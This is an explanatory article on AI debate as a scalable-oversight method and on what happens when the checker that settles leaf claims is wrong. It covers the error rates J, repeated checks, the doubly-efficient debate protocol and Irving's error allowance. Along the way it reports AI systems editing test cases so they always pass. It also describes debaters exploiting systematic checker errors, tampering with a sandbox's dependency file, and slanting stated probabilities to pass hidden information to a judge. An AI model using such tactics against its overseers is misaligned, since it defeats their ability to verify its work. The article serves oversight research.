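# When the fact-checker in an AI debate can be wrong

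## How an AI debate is settled by checking a claim

AI debate is a method for supervising an AI system when the supervisor cannot assess its work alone. Two AI models argue opposite sides of a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, picks the winner. *AI safety via debate* (2018), by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the method. Some versions also give the judge a checker to test the debaters' claims. The checker may be a search tool, a sandbox that runs code, a simulator, a human expert or another AI model. Papers on the theory of debate call it an oracle, though it is usually less reliable than that name suggests.

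### The debate game

Both models see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one model's gain is the other's loss. During training, a developer runs many such debates and adjusts the models towards the behaviour that wins. After training, the developer can use a model's answer without running a debate.

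Irving and colleagues based the method on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If it holds, a debater facing a skilled opponent does best by telling the truth convincingly, and two honest debaters are in equilibrium, meaning neither gains by changing strategy alone. They wrote that whether the claim holds for a given kind of question and judge is an empirical matter.

Part of the optimism about AI debate came from board games. A beginner cannot tell whether a move by a strong Go program is good. But a second copy of the program can play the best reply, the first copy can answer, and so on to the end of the game, when the beginner only has to count the score.

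In the original design, the debaters choose their own answers and may agree, but experimenters often assign the sides instead. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) instructs each debater to defend an assigned statement, not to concede, and to remember that winning is the primary objective. When only one of the two statements is true, one debater must argue for the false one, and the experimenters can count how often that side wins.

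### Narrowing a dispute to one claim

Suppose a model, Alice, has rewritten the code a company uses to bill its customers. The change touches forty files and, among other things, removes a special rule for customers who bought nothing that month. The new code passes every customer's list of purchases to a function, `monthly_total`, which adds them up with pandas, a Python library for data analysis. Alice argues that the change is safe to deploy, and a second model, Bob, argues that it is not. The judge is an engineer who has only ten minutes.

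Bob does not need to discuss all forty files to object that the billing run will fail for customers without purchases. Alice replies that their total comes out as 0 and the bill prints normally. Bob says that `monthly_total` instead returns NaN ("not a number") for an empty list, which makes any later sum that includes it NaN too. A machine can test this in a second. The debate stops at the claim "On the company's servers, `monthly_total` returns 0 for an empty list". This is a leaf claim, a claim small and specific enough for the checker to test directly. The engineer runs the function on an empty list in a sandbox, an environment that cannot affect the live system. The function returns 0, so Alice wins the debate.

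*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2026), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, describes a similar dispute. An argument over a large code change narrows to the value that one function returns, then to a library call inside that function, and finally to which version of the library the production system runs. The word "leaf" comes from picturing all the possible arguments and counterarguments as a tree. The researcher Beth Barnes said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that one debater has the tree in its head and the other walks down it looking for a flawed leaf.

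Irving and colleagues use the task of counting prime numbers to explain why checking only the last claim in a debate can settle the whole debate. Alice states how many primes there are in a huge range and how many of them are in its lower half. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, and Bob points to that half. They repeat this with the half Bob chose until the range holds a single number, which the judge tests for primality. For a range of about a trillion numbers, this takes about forty rounds and one test. Bob can always trace a false total to a false claim about a single number, but he has no false claim to find if Alice is honest.

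If one leaf stands for the whole tree, a mistake at that leaf reverses the verdict. Irving and colleagues make a similar point about debaters who show the judge pieces of evidence: "Debate only works if this revealed context cannot be a lie". Two models cannot usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever uncovers it.

Debate can also go wrong with a perfect checker. In an obfuscated argument, a dishonest debater breaks an easy question into sub-claims so hard that the opponent cannot find the false one, even when both sides know it exists. Prover-estimator debate addresses this problem. Another weakness is that debate assumes two equally able models, one of them truthful, as *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) points out.

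### A sandbox with the wrong library

Suppose instead that somebody set up the sandbox in the billing dispute with pandas 0.21 and never updated it, while the company's servers run 0.22. According to the pandas release notes *Version 0.22.0 (December 29, 2017)*, the sum of an empty series of numbers is NaN in version 0.21 and 0 in version 0.22, so Alice is right. But when the engineer makes the same call as before, the sandbox returns NaN, and Bob wins.

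Alice told the truth, and the engineer chose the right claim to test and read the result correctly. Repeating the test would return NaN every time. Even matching the version number may not be enough, because in pandas 0.20.3 the result depended on whether the machine also had an optional library called bottleneck.

Alice can only respond by narrowing the dispute further and claiming that the sandbox and the servers hold different versions. This works only if Alice suspects the mismatch, the rules allow another round, and the engineer has some other way to find out what the servers run. Otherwise, the training process rewards Bob for a false claim and penalises Alice for a true one. After enough debates with the same sandbox, both models will learn to assert that empty lists return NaN.

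### What each kind of checker establishes

A check nearly always settles a narrower question than the one the judge cares about. Running code shows that a program produced a certain output on one input in one environment. The judge still has to assume that the servers would produce the same output and that 0 is the right thing to print on a bill.

Retrieval establishes only that a source contains certain words. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debaters can mark evidence from reference sources and cite its web address, and the AI judge's instructions include evaluating the credibility of those sources. This evaluation is necessary because a search in the billing dispute might turn up the documentation for pandas 0.21, which is accurate about that version but wrong about the company's servers. A tool that verifies quotations likewise confirms only that the quoted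 words appear in the text.

With a simulator, the judge learns what follows from the simulator's assumptions and starting conditions. The company could replay last month's purchases through a copy of the billing system, but if every customer bought something that month, the replay will pass without processing an empty list. Irving and colleagues noticed that when each step of a simulation includes random noise, a dishonest debater can choose the noise so that every step looks plausible but the final outcome is wildly improbable, which checking one step will not expose.

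A human rater's approval shows that a particular person, with a certain amount of time and information, believed the claim. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, warn that the biases of human evaluators can lead to systematic errors. An AI grader's verdict is even less direct evidence, because it shows only that a model produced a certain label in response to a certain prompt. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out the argument a developer might one day make that a system trained by debate is safe. Where a model stands in for human raters, they ask for evidence that the human judgments are close to reality, and for separate evidence that the model's judgments are close to the humans'. An awkwardly worded question can also cause a grader to make a mistake. In an experiment in *limited verification can hurt debate oversight*,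 an AI checker answered "no" when the text did not address part of the claim.

Much of the theory of debate ignores these differences. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, uses a single oracle to represent human judgment, search results, sensor readings and the output of other software. This is convenient for proofs, but they guarantee only that debate reaches the answer that follows from the oracle's responses. If those responses are wrong, the answer may be false.

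### Kinds of error

A checker makes a false accept when it passes a false claim and a false reject when it fails a true one. The outdated sandbox falsely rejected Alice's claim. If the versions were swapped, with 0.21 on the servers and 0.22 in the sandbox, her claim would be false but would pass, and the faulty code would go live. The false accept rate, a, is the share of false claims that pass, and the false reject rate, r, is the share of true claims that fail. The margin J = 1 − a − r is the probability that a true claim passes minus the probability that a false claim passes.

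Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) observe in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that when a judge's label is the reward for one model's answer, false accepts teach the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while false rejects only withhold reward from good answers. A false reject does more harm in a zero-sum debate, where the reward Alice loses goes to Bob, so he is rewarded for denying something true.

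Whether an error recurs matters just as much. A random error may not recur. For example, an overloaded sandbox might crash on one run in fifty, and a second run would give the right result. A systematic error, such as the one caused by the outdated library, is tied to features of the claim or the answer, so it recurs when the judge repeats the check. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out over training and worry only about systematic ones.

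Some systematic errors are also exploitable, meaning that a debater or a model in training can learn to trigger them. Bob can learn to do this without knowing anything about pandas versions, as long as objections about empty lists keep winning.

A checker's accuracy on ordinary questions can mislead, because the debaters influence which questions it has to answer. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, distinguishes the natural distribution, which is the questions human judges normally receive, from the induced distribution, which is the questions that reach the leaves of a debate, where claims are checked, when the debaters play well. The same distinction applies when the checker is a sandbox. Suppose the sandbox is right on 99 of 100 ordinary calls, and the one failure involves an empty list. If Bob, one of the debaters, steers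 every debate to an empty list, the sandbox will be wrong in nearly every debate it settles.

### Arbitrary judgment

A debate falls back on arbitrary judgment when the truth of the leaf claim no longer decides who wins. The verdict then depends on what the judge would have preferred without help, or on the checker's quirks. Such verdicts can still be quite predictable, in which case the debaters earn their reward by catering to that preference or those quirks.

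Irving and colleagues discuss one such preference, belief bias, which is the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob's rebuttal may need premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not. Some debates have no checker to settle the disagreement. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the judge assesses mathematical solutions, and nobody has code execution, search or a calculator. The judge's instructions warn that Alice might cite results that do not exist, and let the judge decide whether a cited theorem is standard enough to need no proof. A judge with a poor sense of what is standard would reward whichever citations sound familiar.

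The 2018 paper includes a small demonstration of how debaters find a judge's weak spots. Two debaters see a picture of a handwritten digit. The judge, an image classifier, sees only the six pixels that they reveal. One debater argues for the true digit and the other for a false one, and neither can lie about a pixel. Debate raised the judge's accuracy to 88.9%, from 59.4% on six random pixels. The mistakes on random pixels were fairly scattered, but the successful lies in debate clustered on the digits 8 and 9, with a 5 passing for an 8 or a 4 for a 9. Irving and colleagues think a rule of the game probably caused this. Debaters could reveal only the light pixels that make up the digit, so the honest one could never point to a dark spot where an 8 would have a stroke. The debaters searched for their best moves with full access to the judge, so the result describes opponents who know the judge's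 weaknesses perfectly, and training pushes debaters toward that knowledge.

### Error, cost and influence

Even if the checker were always right, checking would still take human time, which *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes as typically among the most expensive resources in oversight. The checking budget is the number of checks a judge can make in one debate. In the ideal game a budget of one is enough, because the debaters narrow their disagreement to a single claim. If a debate ends with five claims still open and the engineer can test only one, the engineer has to choose which to test and decide the other four without a check.

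A debater with influence changes what the checker works from, whereas one who exploits an error only steers the dispute towards a weak spot the checker already has. Alice's forty files might include the one that lists which libraries to install. If the sandbox builds its environment from that file, Alice decides which version of pandas the test uses. The servers still run 0.21, so a line requesting 0.22 is enough to make the false claim pass, even though the sandbox works as its designers intended. Models already do cruder versions of this. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), AI systems in slightly misconfigured training environments for software engineering often edit the test cases so that they always pass.

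Debaters can also influence the judge directly, even when the verdict is correct. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a winning debater may still choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. In their model of debate, a debater can use this freedom to pass the judge information unrelated to the question without materially lowering its chance of winning. Checking a leaf claim would not catch this, since every claim the judge might test can be true.

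## Theory: checkers that make random errors

A checker that errs at random can still keep debaters honest if its verdicts favour true claims by a wide enough margin and the judge uses it often enough. The small model below uses invented numbers to illustrate how margin and frequency trade off.

### How often the judge has to check

Alice can make a true claim or a false one. With probability p the judge checks it, and Alice wins if it passes. In a checked debate, truth therefore beats lying by J = 1 − a − r. When the judge does not check, persuasion decides, and a persuasive lie beats the truth by some margin b. Overall, telling the truth changes Alice's chance of winning by pJ − (1 − p)b. Honesty pays only if this is positive, which means

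p > b/(J + b).

Let b be 0.2, as when a lie wins 60% of unchecked debates and the truth wins 40%. The judge then has to check this often:

| False accept rate (a) | False reject rate (r) | J | Honesty pays if the judge checks more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.8 | 20% of debates |
| 40% | 40% | 0.2 | 50% of debates |
| 50% | 45% | 0.05 | 80% of debates |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | (no rate is enough) |

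At J = 0, true and false claims pass equally often, so a check gives Alice no reason to prefer the truth, and every debate without a check gives her a reason to lie. A checker with J = 0 can still seem accurate. For example, a checker that passes every claim is right 95% of the time if 95% of the claims it ordinarily receives are true.

When J is negative, the checker favours false claims. At J = −0.1, more checking shrinks the liar's advantage from 0.2 to 0.1 but never removes it. If J is lower than −0.2, every extra check increases that advantage. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, call a checker with negative J "anti-informative", and in their analysis of training the sign of J determines whether a model learns or unlearns correct behaviour. A judge who knew that J was negative could reverse the checker's verdicts, but a judge can't tell such a checker from a good one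 from inside a debate.

Instead of checking more debates, the judge can give checked debates more weight in training. If a checked debate counts four times as much as an unchecked one, a checker with J = 0.2 deters lying as well as one with J = 0.8 would without the extra weight. When J = 0, no weighting helps. The share of debates the judge must check rises if training makes lies more persuasive. For example, if b doubles to 0.4, a judge whose checker has J = 0.2 has to check 67% of debates instead of 50%.

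The model's weakest assumption is that a and r are the same for every claim. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) warns that aggregate measures such as J "do not capture the systematic nature of the errors". In a debate, the relevant value is J on the induced distribution, which may be far lower than J on ordinary claims.

### Repeating the check

If errors are random, the judge can run the same check several times and take the majority verdict. If a and r are both 20% and errors are independent, the majority verdict of five runs is wrong only when at least three runs are wrong, which happens about 5.8% of the time. J rises from 0.6 to 0.88.

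Repeating each check is an inefficient way to deter lying. With b = 0.2, running each check five times reduces the share of debates that the judge must check from 25% to about 18%, but the total number of runs almost quadruples. A judge who mainly wants to discourage lying should check more debates once each. Repetition is worthwhile when the verdict in one particular debate matters, as it does to an engineer about to deploy Alice's code.

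Taking a simple majority of repeated checks can also make the results worse when the errors are lopsided. Suppose a checker passes 60% of false claims and 90% of true ones, so its J is 0.3 and a true claim is more likely than a false one to pass a single check. A majority of 101 runs would pass about 98% of false claims and nearly all true ones, leaving J close to zero. The judge should instead require a share of passes between 60% and 90%, such as 75%. Such a cut-off exists whenever J is positive, but the judge needs a rough idea of the error rates to find it.

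AI graders do make random errors like these. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, 29 pairs of answers and asked each model 50 times which answer in a pair was better. The flip rate, the share of verdicts that went against the model's own majority, averaged 13.6%. It was zero for about a third of the questions and above 20% for more than a quarter. Yagubyan deliberately paired answers of similar quality, so easier comparisons would probably give steadier verdicts.

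On average, the majority verdict needed 11 repeats to have a 95% probability of matching the 50-run verdict. Repeating one prompt makes the verdict more consistent, but it doesn't correct the grader's biases, so the 50-run verdict can still be wrong. GPT-4o-mini favoured whichever answer came first on 21 of the 29 questions, and rewording the instructions without changing their meaning altered the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested.

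Repeating a check does not reduce systematic errors, like that of the outdated sandbox. A mix of systematic and random errors is probably more common than either alone. Suppose the 20% error rate consists of 10% of claims that the checker always gets wrong, plus random errors on the rest. A majority of five checks is then wrong about 11% of the time, compared with 5.8% if all errors are random, and no number of repeats brings the rate below 10%.

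Consulting different checkers helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, put 1,000 questions to nine models from seven developers. Each question asked whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 human annotators counted as the right answer. If the models had erred independently, their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, barely more often than the best single model at 71.8%. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, when we would expect fewer than one if their errors were independent.

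Kohli converts this overlap into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k/(1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and φ = 0.391, the panel is worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models of the same kind could never bring it above 1/φ, or about 2.6. Some of these questions divided the human annotators as well, so part of what counts as error may be reasonable disagreement. But the panel did no better on a different task, picking the preferable of two responses, where it was worth 2.0 votes.

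In their work on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that an argument becomes robust to small errors if each human judgment in it rests on enough independent pieces of evidence, combined by majority vote. They caution that this condition "cannot be verified via calls to the oracles". *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum post by an independent student, explains that if one hidden flaw lies behind all the evidence, the majority is wrong as often as any single piece, even though each piece has exactly the error rate assumed in the theory.

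### Doubly-efficient debate

Majority voting deals with a noisy answer to one question, but a long task may depend on thousands of noisy answers, and a slight inaccuracy in each can add up to a wrong conclusion. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, contains a protocol for this situation. The protocol is efficient for both the debater and the judge. An honest debater needs only moderately more computation than the task itself, whereas the original theory of debate could require exponentially more. The number of checks the judge makes does not grow with the length of the task.

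The paper treats a task as a list of instructions, some of which require asking the oracle a yes-or-no question. The oracle answers yes to each question with a fixed probability, and its answers are independent even when a question is repeated. The correct result of the task is defined as the one that the instructions produce more than two-thirds of the time. This makes the randomness part of the task. If 75% of raters would call a study flawed, the correct probability of a yes at that step is 75%, whether or not the study is flawed.

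The paper's example is a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher writes a plan: search the literature, drop any study with a clear methodological flaw, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks, and then run the statistics. Whether a study has a clear flaw is a matter of judgment, so that instruction calls for the oracle, here a pool of human raters. Alice carries out the plan and claims that it leads to a particular conclusion, and Bob disputes this. At each step they do the following:

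1. Alice states a probability. For one study, Alice puts the chance that a rater would find a clear flaw at 3/4.
2. The debaters flip a coin together. A copy of Alice and a copy of Bob each pick a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's number. They add the two and discard the whole-number part. If the result is at most 3/4, the study counts as flawed and Alice leaves it out. For instance, 0.62 and 0.85 add up to 1.47, which gives 0.47, so the study goes.
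3. Bob either accepts the step, in which case the debate moves on, or challenges it, which ends the debate.
4. After a challenge, the judge puts the question to many raters and compares the share who see a flaw with Alice's 3/4. If the two figures are close enough, Alice wins. If not, Bob wins.

If Bob never challenges, the outcome of the final step decides the debate.

The joint coin flip prevents Alice from choosing convenient outcomes and presenting them as random. The result is random as long as either number is. Bob's right to challenge replaces the random checking in the small model above. The judge does not have to audit a fixed share of steps, because Bob has a strong incentive to find the step where Alice's figure is furthest off.

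Bob and the judge use different thresholds, both set by a number d. An honest Bob makes a separate estimate and challenges if Alice's figure differs from it by at least 1/(2d). The judge rules against Alice if the raters' share differs from her figure by at least 1/(4d). The gap between these thresholds protects Bob from random errors in the estimates. If his estimate and the judge's are each within 1/(8d) of the true probability, the judge will uphold any challenge an honest Bob makes.

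### The Lipschitz condition

The right value of d depends on how much small errors in the oracle's probabilities can change the final result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a task K-Lipschitz if changing each of those probabilities by at most some small amount changes the probability of a final "yes" by less than K times that amount.

A task that asks one question and reports the answer has a K of about 1. Majority votes also have a low K. For a vote over 1,001 independent answers that are each "yes" with probability 70%, K is less than 5. K is much higher for a long chain of steps, such as a 1,000-step proof that stands only if a rater approves every step. If the chance of approval at each step drops from 100% to 99.85%, the chance that the whole proof survives drops from 100% to 22%. K for this chain is about 1,000. In general, K can be as large as order T, where T is the number of steps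 in the task.

The protocol sets d to 150K, rounded up, so the probability of the final result changes by less than 1/150 even if every figure Alice states is off by almost 1/d. A related condition can remove the need for a second debater. In *How to Avoid Debate*, a single model can prove its result to the judge when the result would hold even if a small fraction of the oracle's answers were wrong.

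For a K-Lipschitz task, Theorem 6.2 guarantees that if Alice's claim is true, an honest Alice wins with probability at least 3/5, even against a Bob with unlimited computing power. If the claim is false, Alice wins with probability at most 2/5 against an honest Bob. The judge makes on the order of K² checks, regardless of the task's length.

These odds are modest because the plan itself needs to reach the correct result only two-thirds of the time, and the tolerances and sampling errors lower the odds slightly further. Repeating the whole debate and taking the majority outcome improves the odds. Raising the guaranteed 60% to 95% takes roughly 70 independent debates.

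In a second version of the protocol, Alice, rather than the researcher, supplies the plan for the caffeine question and justifies each part of it. The instructions then begin with checking her justification, and Bob can challenge a step in it too. The guarantee stays the same, and the number of checks is of the same order.

### Twenty million checks

After a challenge, the judge draws 192d² log 100 samples, where the logarithm is the natural one. For K = 1, the smallest case of interest, d is 150 and the calculation is

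192 × 150² × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million.

In the caffeine example, nearly 20 million raters would have to say whether one study has a clear flaw. At a minute per answer, that is about 166 years of full-time work. A sandbox that takes one second per run would need 230 days for that many runs. K = 10 requires about 2 billion samples, and the 1,000-step proof requires about 20 trillion.

The number is so high because the judge has to measure the raters' opinion very precisely. At K = 1 the tolerance of 1/(4d) is 1/600, so the judge accepts Alice's figure of 75% only if the measured share is between about 74.8% and 75.2%. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving the tolerance takes four times as many raters. If the oracle always gave the same answer to the same question, one check would be enough, as in the prime-counting example.

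In this theory, a "constant" number of human judgments is one that does not grow with the length of the task. It may still exceed the number needed to do the task without a debate. If the literature search finds 300 studies, the researcher could ask one rater about each. This single run of the plan takes 300 judgments and, by the paper's definition of a correct result, is right more than two-thirds of the time. Even 1,000 repetitions would take only 300,000 judgments. At K = 1, a challenged debate saves human effort only on tasks that require tens of millions of judgments. If K grows with the task, Brown-Cohen and colleagues find that debate saves effort only while K grows more slowly than the square root of T.

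Three things make this requirement less demanding. The judge needs these samples only when Bob issues a challenge, which rarely happens when both debaters are honest. The developer needs human answers only during training, because afterwards it trusts Alice's output unless Bob objects. The figure of 20 million also reflects the proof's generous safety margins. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, shows that the judge could be equally reliable at this step with about 3.3 million samples, a sixth as many.

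Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked the theorem in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The Lean version uses different constants, which they advise readers to trust over the printed ones when in doubt. According to its documentation, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, it covers only the correctness of the protocol, counts only oracle queries as cost, and defines the Lipschitz condition in a way that makes the theorem slightly stronger. Irving (2023) published the protocol's code in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*. In that code, the coin flip is a fixed part of the rules, not something the debaters do. The figure of 20 million samples therefore applies to the protocol as printed and is not a minimum for debate in general.

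The debaters need the same precision as the judge. If Alice sincerely estimates that 74% of raters would see a flaw and the true share is 75%, her error is six times the judge's tolerance, and she loses if Bob challenges. In the proof, an honest debater avoids this by sampling the oracle even more often than the judge does, about 50 million times per step for a task of 1,000 steps at K = 1. In practice, a model would have to predict human opinion from what it learned in training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that assuming such accurate predictions "may attribute too much power to these systems", and ask whether debaters could manage with an oracle that is only approximately right. They also leave open what happens when the judge's oracle answers some questions wrongly, rather than just variably.

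### Slanting within the tolerance

Any tolerance wide enough to allow for sampling error also allows small deliberate distortions. Alice could shift every stated probability slightly in the claim's favour, and neither Bob nor the judge could object. If the judge has the right value of K, this hardly affects the verdict, because the Lipschitz condition limits the distortions' combined effect to less than one percentage point.

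If the judge underestimates K, the distortions can decide the debate. In the 1,000-step proof, if raters approve each step with probability 99.85%, the whole proof should pass only 22% of the time. The judge wrongly assumes that K = 1 and allows errors of up to 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points. Alice puts the chance of approval at 100% for every step. Each figure is off by only 0.15 points, so Alice survives any challenge, and the debate ends in approval of a proof that should usually fail. This is consistent with the theorem, which applies only when the stated K is correct. But the protocol takes K as given, so the judge has to get it from outside the protocol.

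Even with the right K, Alice can use the tolerance for something other than winning. Holland and colleagues consider a debate over whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice also wants the judge to believe that neglected maintenance was to blame, although the cause is not part of the question. She can prove that the bridge is unsafe while favouring evidence that points to that cause.

Their mathematical version uses the protocol above, with a hidden fact that takes one of two values. Alice estimates each probability honestly, then adds a small amount Δ if the fact has one value and subtracts Δ if it has the other. As long as Δ is below 1/(16d), Alice's chance of winning against an honest Bob stays within about 1.4 percentage points of the probability that the plan outputs "yes". For K = 1, Δ can be up to 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points per step.

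Each slant shifts the odds of one coin flip very slightly, but always in the same direction. Holland and colleagues prove that the information the judge receives about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, up to a ceiling set by how uncertain the fact was initially. For a slant of 1/2,400, Δ²T reaches 1 after about 5.8 million steps, so the judge would learn very little this way in an ordinary debate. A challenge can reveal far more, because the judge then sees the exact figure Alice stated and, under most choices of Δ, can tell from that figure alone which way she was slanting.

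As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob challenge Alice's average error over the last W steps as well as her error at a single step. Honest errors tend to cancel out over many steps but a steady slant does not, so the judge can apply a tolerance tighter by a factor of √W. An honest Alice still wins a true claim with probability at least 3/5, while an Alice who keeps up a slant of 1/(d√W) or more wins with probability at most 1/150.

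This requires the judge to sample every step in the window. Catching slants close to 1/(16d) requires a window of about 256 steps, which at K = 1 takes about 11 billion samples. Smaller slants require longer windows. Holland and colleagues claim protection only against the steady slant they studied. A debater who varied the slant's direction from step to step could keep the average error near zero.

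## Theory: checkers that are wrong on particular questions

Suppose a debate can end at any of 1,000 leaf claims, and the checker always misjudges the same ten. A judge who tests a claim at random gets a wrong result 1% of the time, but a debater who can steer the dispute to one of the ten wins every time, no matter how often the judge repeats the check.

If we treat this checker's errors as random and equally common on true and false claims, J is an excellent 0.98, and with b = 0.2 the judge can deter lying by checking about 17% of debates. But on the ten claims the checker misjudges, J is −1, because every true claim fails and every false one passes. If skilled debaters steer every dispute to those claims, the judge would do better without a checker.

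A single error in the judge's test can let the wrong debater win. Suppose the prime-counting game covers about a trillion numbers and the test wrongly rejects one prime. Alice states the correct total, but in each round Bob disputes her correct count for the half that contains this prime. The debate ends with Alice truthfully saying that the number is prime, the test rejects her claim, and Bob wins. If the test instead accepts one number that is not prime, a dishonest Alice can overstate the total by one, counting that number as the extra prime, and Bob cannot expose her.

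Bob doesn't need a trillion possible endings to find a claim the checker misjudges, and few debates would give him that many. If the checker's errors fall at random on 1% of claims and Bob can reach 100 claims, there is a 63% chance that the checker misjudges at least one of them. If he can reach 500, the chance is over 99%.

### An allowance for errors in unknown places

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a way to make debate withstand such errors. Irving treats a debate as a shortcut for a much longer procedure that works through every branch of the argument and puts every leaf question to the checker. According to debate theory, the shortcut gives the same result as the full procedure. If the checker is systematically wrong on some questions, the full procedure has to get around the errors by asking other questions, and few procedures can. A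 developer is more likely to have a procedure that works only when the checker is always right or errs at random.

To improve on this, the developer needs some assumption about how bad the checker is. Irving suggests assuming that it is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a distribution μ. Nobody has to know which ones, but if someone does know where an error lies, as when the engineer discovers the old library in the sandbox, there are more direct ways to deal with it.

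An extra rule then lets Bob, who disputes Alice's claim, pick a set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of μ. Whenever the debate puts one of these questions to the checker, Bob may replace the checker's answer with any answer he likes.

Letting Bob change some of the checker's answers protects the judge from false claims. If Alice's claim is false and only the checker's errors support it, an honest Bob can use his allowance to correct those errors, and the debate then runs as if the checker were right. Since Bob may also change correct answers, Alice cannot rely on any small group of them. Irving concludes that if both debaters have unlimited computing power, in equilibrium Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that survives errors on an ε-fraction of questions.

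With the same 1,000 leaf claims, all equally likely under μ, and ε at 1%, Bob may overwrite up to ten answers. If Alice's conclusion depends on a single leaf claim, Bob can overwrite that answer and win, even if the claim is true. If her conclusion needs a majority of 101 leaf claims and the checker confirms 70, Bob can only reduce that to 60, so Alice still wins.

The checker's mistakes can also count against Alice. Suppose 70 of the 101 claims are true but the checker wrongly rejects ten of them. It confirms 60, Bob overwrites another ten, and Alice loses with 50. An honest Alice is certain to win only if her argument can tolerate errors on a fraction 2ε of the questions, half from the checker and half from Bob. The rule therefore guards against false accepts but causes more false rejects.

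Irving is less sure what happens when the debaters have realistic computing limits. Bob could then overwrite only sets of questions he can describe efficiently, so the equilibrium would protect only against errors in such sets.

### Which questions the fraction refers to

The meaning of "a fraction ε of the questions" depends on whether μ is the natural distribution of questions or the one that skilled debaters induce.

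Under the natural distribution, the assumption is easier to believe but less useful. Irving points out that trained debaters may concentrate on questions so odd that nearly all of them fall within the ε-fraction that people get wrong. The assumption would then be true even though the checker failed in almost every debate. Bob's rule would not help the judge either, because Bob could overwrite every answer that came up, and Alice would never win, even when she was right.

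If μ is the induced distribution, Bob can overwrite the answers to only a small share of the questions asked in the debates. The developer can also observe this distribution by watching what trained debaters do, whereas the natural distribution may be unknown. But the assumption is much stronger, since people have to be right about nearly all of the odd questions too. The induced distribution also changes whenever training changes the debaters, so evidence for the assumption can go out of date.

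The researcher Wei Dai raised a related worry in the comments on the UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI's) online version of the safety case by Buhl and colleagues. Debaters might push human judges into unfamiliar topics, where people give confused answers or need a long time to think. Dai compared this to a debate system that settles physics questions with Newton's laws. Such a checker is right about cannonballs but wrong about particles near the speed of light, and an opponent could exploit its errors.

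Irving replied that one can often know the limits of a theory without having a better one. Before relativity, physicists knew the speeds and scales at which they had tested Newton's laws. A debater could therefore argue that a question lies outside the range in which the checker is trustworthy, and the debate could end without an answer. Irving wanted protocols that report uncertainty when the induced distribution differs too much from the natural one. Such a system declines some questions that its models could answer correctly. Irving conceded that if most of the questions people need answered are of this kind, the method will not be competitive.

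### A snapshot called Cliff

Bob's choice of answers to overwrite has to cover every question that could come up, which makes it far too large to write out in a debate. Irving gets around this with a saved copy of Bob:

1. The debaters receive the question in dispute.
2. The developer saves a snapshot of Bob, called Cliff. For any leaf question, the judge can ask Cliff whether to reject the checker's answer. The developer restores the snapshot after each reply, so Cliff cannot remember earlier questions or adapt to them.
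3. The judge draws sample questions from μ and confirms that Cliff rejects no more than a fraction ε.
4. Alice and Bob debate as usual, except that Bob supplies the answer wherever Cliff rejects the checker's.

Alice and Bob both continue from the point where the developer saved Cliff, so each can anticipate what Cliff will reject. The third step uses few resources because it puts questions only to Cliff, not to the checker. If ε is 1%, a Cliff that keeps to the limit will reject about 100 of 10,000 sample questions, and one that rejects twice the limit will reject about 200. Chance variation is only about 10 to 14 rejections, so the judge can easily tell the two apart. But if the samples come from the natural distribution, a Cliff that rejects every strange question and no ordinary one will pass.

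Cliff must also work out in advance which answers to reject anywhere in the argument, and Irving thinks this could be very hard. It might be possible to build Cliff gradually as the debate moves down the tree, but Irving does not know how. Different branches can lead to the same questions, so Bob cannot simply divide his allowance among them.

### Two objections to the allowance

In a comment on Irving's post, Dai asked how anyone could choose ε. Measuring how often people are wrong requires knowing the correct answers, and nobody knows them for many of the questions that matter.

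Irving offered two partial solutions. In some cases, larger teams with more expertise and time can produce better answers, and comparing the ordinary answers with these gives some idea of ε if μ is known. This would expose mistakes made in haste, but not a bias that the experts share. Alternatively, the developer could raise ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it slightly, an option that Irving said "isn't amazing". This finds the largest ε at which the system still makes useful progress, which may be smaller than the checker's real error rate.

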